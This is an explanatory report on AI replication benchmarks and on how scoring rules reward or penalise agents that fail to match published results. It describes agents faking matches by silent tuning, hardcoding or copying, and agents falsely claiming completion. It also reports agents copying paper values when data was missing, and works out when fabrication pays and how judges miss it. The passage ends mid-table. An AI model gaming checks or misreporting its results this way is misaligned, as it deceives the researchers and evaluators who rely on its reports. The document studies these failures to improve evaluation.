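# Do AI agents report results that fail to replicate? What replication benchmarks test and reward

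## What a replication benchmark asks, and what a mismatch can mean

A replication benchmark gives an AI agent a published research paper, sometimes with the authors' code and data, and tests whether the agent can obtain the paper's results. Many of these benchmarks use machine learning papers, because the experiments are computer programs that anyone with suitable hardware can in principle run again. Checking published results is useful but tedious, which is one reason to want an agent that can do it. The same work (installing software, debugging, running experiments) also makes up much of machine learning research, so an agent's score gives some idea of how much of that research AI could take over. Both uses of the benchmark depend heavily on what the agent does when its result differs from the published one.

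Here, an AI agent is a language model plus a scaffold. The scaffold is the software that gives the model memory, tools such as a command line, and a loop in which it acts, reads the outcome and acts again. At the end, the agent submits its code and usually a written report, which may include a self-assessment, the agent's own statement of whether it obtained the result.

### Two kinds of task

In a reproduction, the agent runs a paper's original code on its original data. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) sets tasks of this kind. Even on these tasks, the scaffold affects accuracy. Spending a few days adapting a general-purpose scaffold more than doubled accuracy on the hardest level, according to *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, a post by the same team on AI Snake Oil.

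A replication requires more, because the agent has to write new code from the paper's description (in other sciences it may also mean collecting new data). *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent the paper and a sheet of clarifications, and bars it from using the authors' repository. The term "replication benchmark" covers both kinds of test. MLE-bench often appears in the same lists, but its tasks are Kaggle competitions, where the aim is a high score rather than a match with a published number.

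*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sets the agent's task according to what was released with each paper. If a paper comes with code, data and trained weights, the agent only has to run them. Without the weights it must train the model, and without the code it must implement the method itself. The best of four agents in each group reproduced 41%, 27% and 15% of the papers respectively.

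Researchers do not use "replication" and "reproducibility" consistently. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) uses "independent reproducibility" for what this report calls replication, and other writers swap the meanings of the two words.

Graders usually work from a rubric, a list of criteria that often carry different weights. An expert can take tens of hours to grade one attempt, so the grader is often a language model (an "LLM judge") that compares the agent's work with the rubric.

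In an invented example, a paper reports that its image classifier reaches 79.4% accuracy on a standard test set. That figure is the target result, the number the agent has to obtain. The benchmark's designers set a tolerance of one percentage point either way, so anything from 78.4% to 80.4% counts as a match. The agent builds and trains the classifier and gets 76.1%. The 3.3-point gap is larger than the tolerance, so it counts as a discrepancy.

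Whether 76.1 counts as a mismatch with the published 79.4 depends on the tolerance. Raff accepted, as a last resort, any result within 10% of the published number, and 76.1 is about 4% below it. This is why Salunkhe and colleagues fix the configuration, metric, target value and passing threshold for every paper before any agent starts.

### Where the 3.3 points could have gone

The agent may have made a mistake, such as training for half as long as the paper prescribes or leaving out a preprocessing step. The most common agent error that Salunkhe and colleagues found, in 63 of 400 runs, was implementing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. An agent that works this way can't tell which step caused its result to fall short of the paper's.

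A mismatch can also occur when the code is right but the machine is different. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran the same models on five computing clusters and found that accuracy on a thirty-question mathematics test varied by up to 8%. Changing only the evaluation software changed one model's accuracy from 22.2% to 17.7% and left another's unchanged. They averaged that comparison over three runs, and with only thirty questions, some of the gap may be noise. Hardware can affect results because computers round the results of arithmetic, and different hardware adds numbers in a different order, so the rounding differs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) cites work showing that this can change a language model's output even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove chance from its choice of words.

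Training involves chance too. A neural network starts from random weights and sees its training data in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Changing the seed changes the accuracy, but fixing it does not always make the result repeatable. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports fifty training runs of one network with the same seed, in which the graphics processor's arithmetic alone produced roughly 80% of the usual spread in accuracy. Software settings can now force deterministic arithmetic, but the original experiment may not have used them.

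The original code may also do something the paper does not mention. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real cases of this from bug reports and reproducibility studies. In one, the paper scales and shifts a layer's values by two learned quantities, while the code first maps both quantities into the range from 0 to 1. Such gaps arise when different people write the paper and the code, when the text simplifies the method, or when the manuscript isn't updated after a late change to the code. If code like that produced the 79.4%, an agent that followed the paper exactly could get 76.1% without making a mistake.

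Materials may also be missing or ambiguous. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) recorded every obstacle they met in 22 attempts to replicate highly cited AI papers. Twelve of the papers described their implementation ambiguously. For five papers, the dataset online did not match the one described in the paper, and all five attempts failed.

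Finally, the paper may be wrong. The 79.4% could be a typo, a score on data that leaked into training, or the luckiest of several runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested a family of small models whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on mathematics tests. They averaged over ten seeds on the smaller tests and found no statistically significant improvement over the starting model.

Any of these causes can produce 76.1%, and two or three can act at once. The number shows how far apart the results are, but not why. To separate the causes, the agent needs more runs, the authors' software environment, a line-by-line comparison of code and paper, or an answer from the authors. Comparing code and paper is hard. The best language models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested found 46.7% of the real discrepancies between the two.

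A match is also ambiguous. Code can run without errors and score well while implementing a different method from the one in the paper, and two mistakes can cancel each other out.

### Whether 3.3 points exceed chance

Random variation is the only cause the agent can test on its own, by rerunning its code with different seeds. The amount to expect varies widely. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) trained each model 100 times, changing only the seed. A small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images, averaged 78.16% with a standard deviation of 0.27 points, and its best and worst runs were 1.31 points apart. A 101-layer ResNet (an older type of image network) on a set of flower photographs averaged 81% with a standard deviation of 1.78 points, and its best and worst runs were 9.02 points apart. Both averages are close to the invented 79.4%,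 but a gap of 3.3 points is far larger than any the seeds produced in the first setting and unremarkable in the second.

The calculation is short. Say the agent makes *n* runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. If the paper's figure is one more run of the same experiment, it should fall, 95% of the time, within

*m* ± *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n*)

where *t* comes from Student's t distribution (4.30 for three runs, 2.26 for ten). With a mean of 76.1% and the two spreads just given, the ranges are:

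| Standard deviation between seeds | Range from 3 runs | Range from 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 points | 74.8% to 77.4% | 75.5% to 76.7% |
| 1.78 points | 67.3% to 84.9% | 71.9% to 80.3% |

In the top row, 79.4% lies outside the range even after three runs, so seeds do not explain the gap and the agent should look for another cause. In the bottom row, 79.4% lies inside the range after ten runs, so the discrepancy is not evidence against the paper or the agent's code. Nor does it support them, because three runs with that much spread would rule out almost nothing.

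The formula assumes a roughly bell-shaped spread, which is a reasonable assumption for most of the image classifiers that Coakley and Gundersen trained but a poor one for many of their forecasting models. It also assumes that the paper reports a single run. If the paper reports an average of several runs, the range should be narrower. If it reports the best of several, the agent should compare that result with the best of the same number of its own runs. Ten runs on one machine also can't show what results another machine would produce. The practical obstacle is that ten runs take ten times as much computing time as one.

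### How often people fail to match a paper

Raff spent years implementing machine learning papers from scratch, without looking at the authors' code. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and he reproduced 162 of 255 papers (63.5%). Because one person made all the attempts, the failures partly reflect him. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (2020), an essay for the online magazine The Gradient, he writes that he could not reproduce any of the Bayesian or fairness papers he tried, but does not conclude that those fields are irreproducible. He also emailed 50 authors with questions, and reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, compared with 1 of the other 24. Authors who answer email may also write clearer papers, but a difference that large suggests that Raff often failed because the paper left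 out a detail he needed.

Gundersen and colleagues used the original authors' materials when they could find them and spent up to 40 hours on each paper. They reproduced, at least in part, six of the seven papers with public code and data, and five of the fifteen with only public data. The samples are small and the papers are famous, so neither rate will apply exactly to ordinary papers. Public code and data also don't guarantee success. Siegel and colleagues reviewed reports from a 2022 reproducibility challenge and found 28 papers with fully available code and data, 10 of which had been only partly reproduced.

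Failure to match a paper's results is ordinary. Competent researchers with good materials fail perhaps a third of the time, and more often when the code is missing. An agent that claimed a match on every paper it tried would be claiming better results than any of these researchers, so someone should check its logs.

These rates do not apply to every benchmark, however. The CORE-Bench team reproduced its 90 papers by hand before giving them to agents, so a mismatch there is fairly strong evidence that the agent made an error. A benchmark can also include non-reproducible tasks, where the correct answer is that the result cannot be obtained from the materials given.

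### What the agent can do about it

Suppose the agent has its 76.1% and some of its budget left. Its possible responses, with the sentence that each might put into the final report, look like this:

| Response | What happened | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging | The agent states the mismatch | "Accuracy was 76.1%; the paper reports 79.4%. The result did not match." |
| Diagnosis | It finds the cause and gives evidence | "Ten seeds averaged 76.1% (standard deviation 0.27). The authors' code adds a step that the paper omits. With that step, accuracy is 79.2%." |
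| Stopping early | It quits with the question open | "The training pipeline is complete and runs without errors." |
| Substitution | It runs an easier experiment, here with half the image classes | "The method reaches 79.6% accuracy." |
| Silent tuning | It changes settings until the number fits and does not mention the search | "Accuracy was 79.3%, in line with the paper." |
| Hardcoding | It writes the result into the code as a constant | "Running the script gives 79.4%, which matches the paper." |
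| Copying | It takes the number from the paper, the web or an output file that came with the code | "Accuracy was 79.4%, which matches the paper." |

Some of these are acceptable if the agent discloses them. Stopping when the budget runs out is reasonable, provided the report includes the 76.1%. The budget was rarely the problem in RECLAIM, where failed attempts used 29% of their budgets on average. A smaller experiment can also be informative, as long as nobody mistakes it for the original.

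Tuning is the hardest case to judge, because a paper that leaves out its learning rate forces anyone replicating it to try several. Tuning is misleading when an agent uses the published number to decide when to stop searching and doesn't disclose the search. This can happen without any change to the method. If the standard deviation across seeds is 1.78 points, the best of twenty seeds will on average be about 3.3 points above the mean, so an agent whose true average is 76.1% can expect to reach 79.4% by running the same code twenty times and reporting the best run.

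In the table, the reports for silent tuning, hardcoding and copying are hard to tell from the report of an honest success. A grader who saw only the final report would have to rate all three above the agent that flagged its 76.1%. The differences are in the code and the logs. Starace and colleagues rerun the agent's submission on a clean machine, which helps separate computed results from ones the agent left in a file. Salunkhe and colleagues treat the agent's self-assessment as an unverified claim and have an LLM judge trace each number to the run that produced it. A hardcoded constant, a number copied from the paper or a stand-in for the target result brings the score to zero.

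## What the scoring rules of PaperBench, CORE-Bench and MLE-bench reward

PaperBench, CORE-Bench and MLE-bench give no points for reporting that a result did not match. If an agent gets 76.1% where the paper reports 79.4% and reports the mismatch, it loses the points for that result in PaperBench and keeps the rest. In CORE-Bench, 76.1% is the right answer if the paper's own code produces it, whatever the paper claims. MLE-bench has no published number for the agent to match.

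### How PaperBench turns a paper into a score

For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers that ICML, a large machine learning conference, had selected for talks or spotlights in 2024. They wrote a rubric for each paper with one of its authors, and each rubric took several weeks.

Each rubric is a tree. Its root is a broad requirement, for example that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. Each level below splits the requirements above it into narrower ones, down to leaves that an expert who knows the paper could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, from 69 in the smallest to 1,963 in the largest.

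The judge marks each leaf 1 or 0. Each parent's score is the average of its children's scores, weighted by their relative importance. The root's score, calculated the same way, is the replication score for the paper. PaperBench's headline figure is the mean replication score over all 20 papers.

Suppose the rubric for the invented image classifier had just three leaves: correct code (weight 2), a completed training run (weight 1) and the published accuracy (weight 2). An agent that wrote the right code, ran it and got 76.1% would score

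(2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 60%

Those three leaves represent the three types PaperBench uses. A code development leaf requires a correct implementation of some part of the method. An execution leaf requires a particular step to happen when the code runs. A result-match leaf requires the outcome to agree with the paper.

Result-match leaves often require only loose agreement with the paper. One, for a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget, requires only that removing a certain term from the method lowers the average score in every setup, by any amount. Starace and colleagues also tell the agent that they will look for the paper's general trends and allow a reasonable margin of error, which they don't quantify. A 3.3-point shortfall could therefore pass on a leaf about whether the new classifier beats the old one but fail on a leaf that specifies 79.4%.

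Result-match leaves are also scarce. The counts that Starace and colleagues list for each paper add up to 3,674 code leaves, 4,076 execution leaves and 566 result-match leaves, so fewer than 7% concern the result itself. These counts don't show how heavily each type is weighted, but the weaker agents' scores allow a rough estimate. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 5.0% on code, zero on the other two types, and 3.2% overall. GPT-4o scored 7.7% on code, almost nothing on the other two, and 4.1% overall. These scores suggest that code carries between half and two thirds of the total weight, with execution and results sharing the rest, so an agent whose only failure is a wrong final number can still score well.

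### The clean re-run and the judge

The agent must supply a script for the re-run on a clean machine. Without it, the repository scores zero on every execution and result-match leaf. For result-match leaves, the judge considers only result files that the re-run created or changed, so a table of numbers left over from the agent's own session doesn't count.

This blocks one route to a false match but leaves another open. If the script calls a program that simply writes 79.4 to a file, the file is new, and it goes to the judge like any other. What else the judge sees depends on the type of leaf:

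| Material | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| README and other documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reproduction script | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log of the re-run | No | Yes | Yes |
| Files produced by the re-run | No | No | Yes |

The judge can therefore see a hardcoded constant in a source file when it grades the code, but not when it grades the number that the constant produced. The judge grades each leaf separately, so the result-match leaf can still pass even if the judge spots the constant and fails the code leaf.

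PaperBench uses a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, as its judge. To test the judge's reliability, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the model's grades with their own. They measured agreement with an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of true passes it found. A perfect judge would score 1, and random grading scored 0.49. The o3-mini judge scored 0.83 and cost about $66 per submission.

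The judge agreed with the human graders most on result-match leaves (F1 of 0.94) and least on code (0.72), which makes sense because comparing two numbers is easier than deciding whether a program implements a method. The 0.94 is reassuring for honest submissions, but Starace and colleagues leave testing judges on adversarial submissions, which are built to deceive, to future work. A judge that reads output files accurately could still give credit for fabricated results.

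### What an honest failure earns in PaperBench

An agent cannot earn a result-match leaf by documenting a mismatch. The judge gives a 1 if the outcome of the re-run agrees with the paper's result and a 0 if it doesn't, and is instructed to consider only that criterion. An explanation earns no partial credit, and there is no fourth type of leaf for the quality of the report. An agent that ran ten seeds and ruled out chance therefore gets the same 0 on that leaf as an agent that never mentioned the mismatch.

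The agent still keeps the credit it earned for code and execution. In its instructions, Starace and colleagues tell it not to worry if it fails to reproduce parts of the paper, because it will get partial credit for the others. They also require a README that describes what the agent achieved and what running the script should produce. They don't ask for a list of what failed to match, so an agent could follow the instructions and leave out every failure.

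Other instructions discourage the agent from admitting failure. In the basic scaffold, Starace and colleagues tell the agent to aim for the best possible score and not to stop until it has replicated all the paper's results. An agent that took this literally could end with a result missing only if it ran out of time.

Starace and colleagues read several of the logs and found that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often finished early, claiming either that it had completed the whole replication or that it had hit a problem it could not solve. The claims of completion were false by the benchmark's measure, since the best single run by any of those models in that scaffold scored 55%. Reporting an unsolved problem, however, flags the failure, which is what a user would want. The scoring treats the two alike, and Starace and colleagues do not count how often each occurred. They treat both as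 signs that the models cannot sustain long tasks, and add that the models mostly justified stopping by claiming that their instructions called for only a partial reproduction.

To keep models from stopping early, Starace and colleagues built a second scaffold that removed the option to stop and prompted the model to take one step at a time. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored higher when they had to keep working than when they could stop with an explanation. The average score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% for o1 and from 2.6% to 8.5% for o3-mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, which the researchers suspect was due to the new prompts.

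Those scores date from the launch in April 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced all the ones tested. People with or studying for a machine learning doctorate reached 41.4% on three of the papers after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 reached 26.6% on the same three. On result-match leaves, no model scored above 1.4%, even with 36 hours to work, and the human experts scored 8.9%. The launch agents therefore almost never obtained an accepted match, whether honestly or not, regardless of what the rules encouraged.

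PaperBench also treats the published findings as correct. Starace and colleagues selected papers with enough detail for someone to replicate them, but did not require that anyone had. They mention that the original authors' code is often incomplete or contains bugs. If a published result is wrong, a careless replication that happens to match it gets credit for that leaf, while a careful one does not.

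### CORE-Bench: the code supplies the answer

*CORE-Bench* avoids that last problem because it does not use the published number. Its tasks come from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code with the software environment it needs. The agent answers 181 questions about the output of code from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. One question might ask for the test accuracy of a network after its tenth round of training. Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty. On the easiest level, the agent gets the finished output and only has to find the answer in it. On the middle level, it gets a packaged environment and instructions for running it. On the hardest level, it gets the paper's README and must install everything itself. The best agent in 2024 completed 60% of the tasks on the easiest level, 58% on the middle level and 21% on the hardest.

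Siegel and colleagues made the answer key by running each paper's code three times and recording the output. If the output varied, they accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the kind of range calculated earlier for repeated runs of the image classifier.

Say the three runs gave accuracies of 0.840, 0.843 and 0.846. The mean is 0.843 and the standard deviation is 0.003, so the same formula gives

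0.843 ± 4.30 × 0.003 × √(1 + 1/3) = 0.843 ± 0.015

Any answer from 0.828 to 0.858 counts as correct. If the paper's own table listed 0.860, an agent that copied it would fail, and an agent that ran the code and reported 0.843 would pass, even without noticing the discrepancy. In this respect, CORE-Bench rewards honest reporting of the computed number more directly than PaperBench does.

The interval is wide, about five standard deviations on each side, so a slightly faulty run can still pass. But only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary from run to run. For the rest, the three runs give identical results, so the standard deviation is zero and the interval is a single value.

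### Why no CORE-Bench task has "this does not reproduce" as its answer

Siegel and colleagues admitted a paper to CORE-Bench only if its code ran in under 45 minutes, gave results with little variance and reproduced on their own machines. They started from 5,090 CodeOcean packages and kept 90. One rejected paper's code printed a "spike probability" of 0.423 on the first run and 0.783 on the second. The filter made the benchmark gradable, but it also removed this discrepancy, which an agent checking the paper for a journal ought to report.

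CORE-Bench gives two reasons for leaving out irreproducible papers. First, it tests whether an agent can obtain the code's output, not whether the paper reports that output correctly, so its developers "did not see a need to include irreproducible papers". Second, checking one ordinary paper can take a few hours, and they needed about a hundred, so they turned to a site whose packages mostly run without trouble.

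Negative cases would have taken even more work. One successful run is enough to establish that a result can be reproduced, but a failed run is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the person running the code may have installed the wrong version of a library. Someone has to rule out such mistakes before putting "this does not reproduce" in an answer key.

As a result, an agent that assumes every CORE-Bench paper is reproducible is always right on that point, although that assumption fails for many ordinary papers with public code and data. Siegel and colleagues suggest that journal editors and conference organisers could use agents to assess submissions. Editors would mainly want to know which submissions fail to reproduce, and a high CORE-Bench score is not evidence that an agent can identify them.

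In CORE-Bench, the agent fills in a file with one value per question, and Siegel and colleagues mark the task correct only if every value is right. A task can have up to eight questions. An agent that answers seven correctly and honestly reports that it could not obtain the eighth value scores zero, the same as one that gets all eight wrong, so an agent that is missing a value can't lower its score by guessing and may raise it.

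Siegel and colleagues wrote prompts for their own agent that fit these rules. They instructed it to "make your best guess" when unsure, never to refuse a task by saying that it cannot do it, and to strip any additional text from its answers. Other developers can write their own prompts, but these instructions are sensible for anyone who wants a high score.

The advice can lead an agent to report an inference as if it had read the result, as one log shows. A question required the *p*-value (a measure of how easily chance could produce a result) printed in a particular plot. The agent, running on GPT-4o, opened two other plots. A vision model inferred that the *p*-value was probably above the usual threshold because the error bars in one of them crossed zero, and the agent submitted "> 0.05". The grader marked it wrong. A reader of the file could not have known that the agent had never looked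 at the right plot. Siegel and colleagues present this as a failure to find information, which it also is.

### MLE-bench: a leaderboard in place of a published result

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. The agent trains a model and submits its predictions for test cases whose answers it does not have. *MLE-bench* scores the predictions and compares the score with the competition's final human leaderboard. In a contest with a thousand or more teams, a place in the top 10% earns a bronze medal. The headline figure is the percentage of attempts that win any medal.

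When MLE-bench launched, the best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold built for Kaggle, won medals in 16.9% of competitions. A year later, *The FM Agent* (2025) reported 43.56% on the full set for its own system. *EurekAgent* (2026) reported 85.71%, but this isn't comparable with the other two figures because it represents six medals in seven selected competitions from the easier part of the benchmark, with one run each.

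When there is no published result to compare against, the closest thing to an unwelcome discrepancy is a score that looks too good. An agent normally sets aside part of its training data to estimate how well its model will do. If the task is to predict a lung disease and scans of the same patient end up in both the training data and the part set aside, the model can recognise the patient, and the estimate could come out at 99%. A careful data scientist would distrust that number and check whether data had leaked between the two sets.

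If the leak affects only the agent's own estimate, the agent gains nothing by trusting that estimate, because the medal depends on the hidden test set. Trusting it may even hurt the agent's result. Chan and colleagues saw one agent's medal count fall at times as its run went on, because its scaffold was imperfect at choosing the best attempt.

Exploiting a leak that reaches the test cases, however, raises the medal count. Chan and colleagues took some precautions. In a competition on lung fibrosis, for instance, they split the data by patient so that no patient's records appear in both the training and test sets. For many competitions, though, Kaggle never released the test answers, so they made new test sets from the public training data, which means the answers are on the internet.

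To prevent cheating, MLE-bench forbids agents from writing predictions by hand or looking at other people's solutions. A program compares the agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks for the competition, and Chan and colleagues disqualify any attempt that is more than 60% similar to one of them. They also supply a tool that uses a language model to check the agent's logs for signs that it wrote the submission by hand, called on another language model for help, or tried to get at data or code by unauthorised means. At launch the tool flagged some submissions, including 14.1% of o1-preview's medal winners, but manual checks found that every flag was false.

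No rule rewards an agent for reporting a leak or an implausible score. The agent only has to hand in a file of predictions, and its stated goal is the best possible score. Suppose the files it legitimately received contain a leak, such as a row number that reveals the answer. Using the leak involves no handwritten predictions, outside help or unauthorised access, so it would probably pass all three questions. An agent that noticed the leak, reported it and didn't use it would place lower than one that used it.

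### When a false match pays

The value of a false match depends on three quantities. Let *H* be the score for an honest failure, *M* the score for an accepted match, and *p* the chance that the grader detects a false one. If detection brings the whole score down to zero, an agent that fakes or silently tunes its way to a match can expect

(1 − *p*) × *M*

This is more than *H* whenever

*p* < 1 − *H*/*M*

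In the three-leaf rubric above, *H* is 60 and *M* is 100, so a false match pays if the chance of detection is below 40%. Other rubrics give very different thresholds:

| Design of the score | *H* | *M* | A false match pays if detection is less likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result carries 5% of the weight | 95 | 100 | 5% |
| The result carries 40% of the weight | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| The whole score depends on the result | 0 | 100 | 100% |

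Partial credit discourages an agent from making up results. An agent that already has 95 points can gain only five more by fabricating the rest, and it risks losing much of what it has. In the bottom row, which resembles CORE-Bench, an agent without the answer has no points to lose, so making up a number raises its expected score if there is any chance the fabrication will go undetected.

The calculation changes if detection costs only the points for the result. The honest agent did not have those points either, so a detected false match scores *H*, the same as honesty. The expected score is then

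(1 − *p*) × *M* + *p* × *H*

which is never below *H*. Even with a 90% chance of detection, the false match in the three-leaf rubric averages 64 points against 60. To make honesty the better choice, detection has to carry a fine. If it costs the result and another *D* points besides, the threshold becomes (*M* − *H*) / (*M* − *H* + *D*). A fine of 20 points makes a false match unprofitable once the chance of detection exceeds 67%.

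PaperBench applies both kinds of penalty, but to different offences. Starace and colleagues give each paper a blacklist of websites, including the paper's own repository. They search the agents' logs for those addresses, review the hits by hand and set the score to zero if the agent used one. This happened in 10 of 646 runs. PaperBench has no such rule for false results. If the judge catches one, it marks the leaf 0, the same score an honest mismatch would get. For tuned and hardcoded results, PaperBench therefore fits the second case, in which a false match never scores lower than an honest mismatch.

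An agent that hardcodes a constant may lose the code leaf for that experiment, a small penalty, because the judge reads the source code when grading that leaf. Tuning carries a similar risk wherever the rubric specifies the settings. One leaf, for example, requires the agent to train a language model with the settings listed in the paper's appendix, and an agent that quietly changed them would fail it. An agent can tune without this risk only where the paper leaves something open, such as the random seed or an unstated learning rate. Tuning of this kind is also nearly undetectable, because the final code is genuine, the number is real, and the judge sees only the finished repository, not the abandoned attempts in the agent's session.

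PaperBench gives agents a small incentive to produce a false match. Its rubric has many more leaves for code than for results, and tuning takes time, so an agent trying only to maximize its score would usually do better to implement another experiment than to spend hours raising one number by three points.

The arithmetic shows what an agent would do if it calculated perfectly how to maximize its score, but actual agents may not behave that way. The agents in PaperBench did not see the rubric or its weights, and a benchmark score does not benefit a model unless someone uses it for training. Training on such a score could teach a model to produce false matches without any calculation, because the attempts that contained them scored higher. Starace and colleagues say they cannot rule out loopholes, and they leave the question of whether agents would exploit them to later work.

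### Fixing the target in advance

Despite these gaps, replication benchmarks have an advantage over most tests of AI research because the agent doesn't choose what counts as success. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of systems that carry out research on their own, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) value replication benchmarks for turning the question "did it do science?" into something a person can check. An agent doing original research picks its own problem and comparison, and may run many experiments before it writes one up. Its claim, they warn, may rest on a weak baseline or on a result selected afterwards from many attempts. In a replication, somebody else has named the quantity and its value before the agent starts, so if the agent's classifier falls short on accuracy, the agent cannot switch to a different measure and present that as the finding.

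Ding and colleagues see the same pattern in the most credible discoveries that language models have contributed to. In FunSearch, a system that has produced new mathematical results, a language model writes programs and a separate evaluator runs and scores them without using the model's own assessment.

Scientists who study people have a similar safeguard called preregistration, in which they publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting any data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes it for studies in which AI agents are the subjects. The paper lists the habits preregistration is meant to prevent, including outcome switching (measuring several things and reporting the one that worked) and optional stopping (collecting data until the result looks right).

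A fixed target deals with the first of these but makes the second easier. Unlike a psychologist who preregisters a study, an agent replicating a paper has the exact result in advance, so it can try new seeds until one matches it.

An outsider could discover such a search only from a record of all the runs, and these records are uncommon. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working research systems and found released code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a particular run for only 38%. A reader who has only the code can check that the program works, but not how many attempts preceded the reported one.

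A fixed target can also be wrong, and the benchmark will go on paying for it.

One remedy is to specify, along with the target number, how many seeds to run, which settings the agent may change, and how to choose the run it reports. The grader would then need the log of every run. None of the three benchmarks scores results this way. RECLAIM, whose judge traces each reported number to the run that produced it, comes closer. Another remedy is to withhold the target number from the agent. CORE-Bench does something like this, since its questions name a quantity without giving its value. This would be harder in PaperBench, because the agent has to learn the method from the paper, which also contains the results.

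## Controlled experiments: showing the agent the published result or asking it to confirm

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing the published result changes an agent's answers. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, they gave the agent the same tasks with and without the original paper, using SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark built from social science papers. They then ran the tasks again with a prompt that pressed the agent to match the original paper.

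### Ten tasks with no right number

SocSci-Repro-Bench has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The agent gets the original code and data and answers questions about the results, so every task is a reproduction. An answer can be a coefficient to three decimal places, a yes or no, or a reading of a plot.

For ten of the tasks, the right answer is "No Data", because the materials lack something needed to compute the result. One paper, on cheating in online surveys, used a German sample and an American one, but its public files include only the German data. An agent can compute the proportion of Germans who cheated (0.236) but not the proportion of Americans. The questions about these two proportions both end with an instruction to report "No Data" if the data are lacking, so the wording doesn't reveal which one is impossible to answer. Many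 answerable questions don't include this instruction, though, so its presence is a hint that the data may be missing.

The researchers first ran each paper's code three times by hand. They kept a result only if it came out the same every time and agreed with the published one, so they dropped a question whose answer came out as 3.73, 3.74 and 3.73. They also removed saved result files, titles and author names, and disabled web search. This left an agent without the paper almost no source to copy a number from except its memory of the training data. Memory seems unlikely to have helped much, since when the agents were asked to guess each paper's title, authors, journal and year, Claude Code got all four right for 11.1% of the papers and Codex for none.

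Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran on Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's, Codex, ran on GPT-5.3-Codex. Each completed the whole benchmark three times. Codex averaged only 47.2% with Claude Code's prompt, so the researchers added guidance to its prompt on fixing broken file paths and missing software. With that guidance, Codex answered 62.1% of the tasks correctly, compared with 93.4% for Claude Code. Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of tasks, while Claude Code always produced one.

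When they weren't given the paper, both agents correctly identified all ten non-reproducible tasks in all three runs. An agent that gave up easily would also do well on these tasks. Claude Code scored 93.4% overall, so it can't have given up often, but Codex made enough errors on other tasks that it might have.

### Adding the paper

When the researchers added a PDF of the paper to the files, overall accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.5% for Claude Code and from 62.1% to 65.4% for Codex. On the ten non-reproducible tasks, accuracy fell from 100% to 63.3% for Claude Code and from 100% to 90.0% for Codex.

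Alizadeh and colleagues attribute both changes to what the paper contains. Its description of the study can help an agent work out which files to run and in what order, and Codex failed to produce an answer less often when it had the paper (12.2% of tasks). But the paper also contains the results, and they argue that when the data were missing, the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't compute it.

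The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. An agent could also answer wrongly because it used the wrong data file, and the only way to tell is to compare each wrong answer with the published result. Some of the questions may have encouraged copying. One begins "Based on Figure 5", and an agent with the paper can look at that figure. However, Claude Code's standard instructions were to answer strictly from the outputs it had reproduced. Codex's prompt had no such instruction, yet Codex made fewer of these errors.

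Copying may also account for part of the rise in overall accuracy. Because the researchers kept only results on which code and paper agreed, an agent can get full marks on each of the other 211 tasks by copying the published result. The reported averages imply that accuracy on those tasks rose from about 93.1% to 96.0% for Claude Code and from 60.3% to 64.2% for Codex. It isn't possible to tell from the scores how much of that gain came from copying and how much from running the code better.

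### Asking for agreement with the paper

For the next experiment, the researchers again gave the agent the PDF and wrote a prompt in the voice of the project's principal investigator, who wants to report uncertainty "as accurately and transparently as possible". The investigator asks the agent to answer the questions again, try other "analytically defensible approaches" and submit whichever results "most closely align" with the paper. This amounts to telling the agent to choose results by how close they come to the published ones, although, as Alizadeh and colleagues point out, nothing in the request sounds improper. They hold that the agent should report any disagreement between the code and the paper.

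With this prompt, overall accuracy was 94.1% for Claude Code and 74.1% for Codex. Codex now failed to answer only 0.5% of tasks. On the non-reproducible tasks, Claude Code scored 70.0% and Codex 60.0%.

The researchers present these last two figures as declines but use a different baseline for each agent. They compare Claude Code's 70.0% with its 100% without the paper, and Codex's 60.0% with its 90.0% with the paper. Both agents had the paper when they received the confirmatory prompt, so both results should be compared with the scores with the paper. On that comparison, Claude Code rose from 63.3% to 70.0% and Codex fell from 90.0% to 60.0%.

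Each agent did ten tasks three times in each condition, giving 30 answers per condition. The table shows how many were correct, with 95% confidence intervals calculated by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions from small samples.

| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 30 of 30 (89% to 100%) | 30 of 30 (89% to 100%) |
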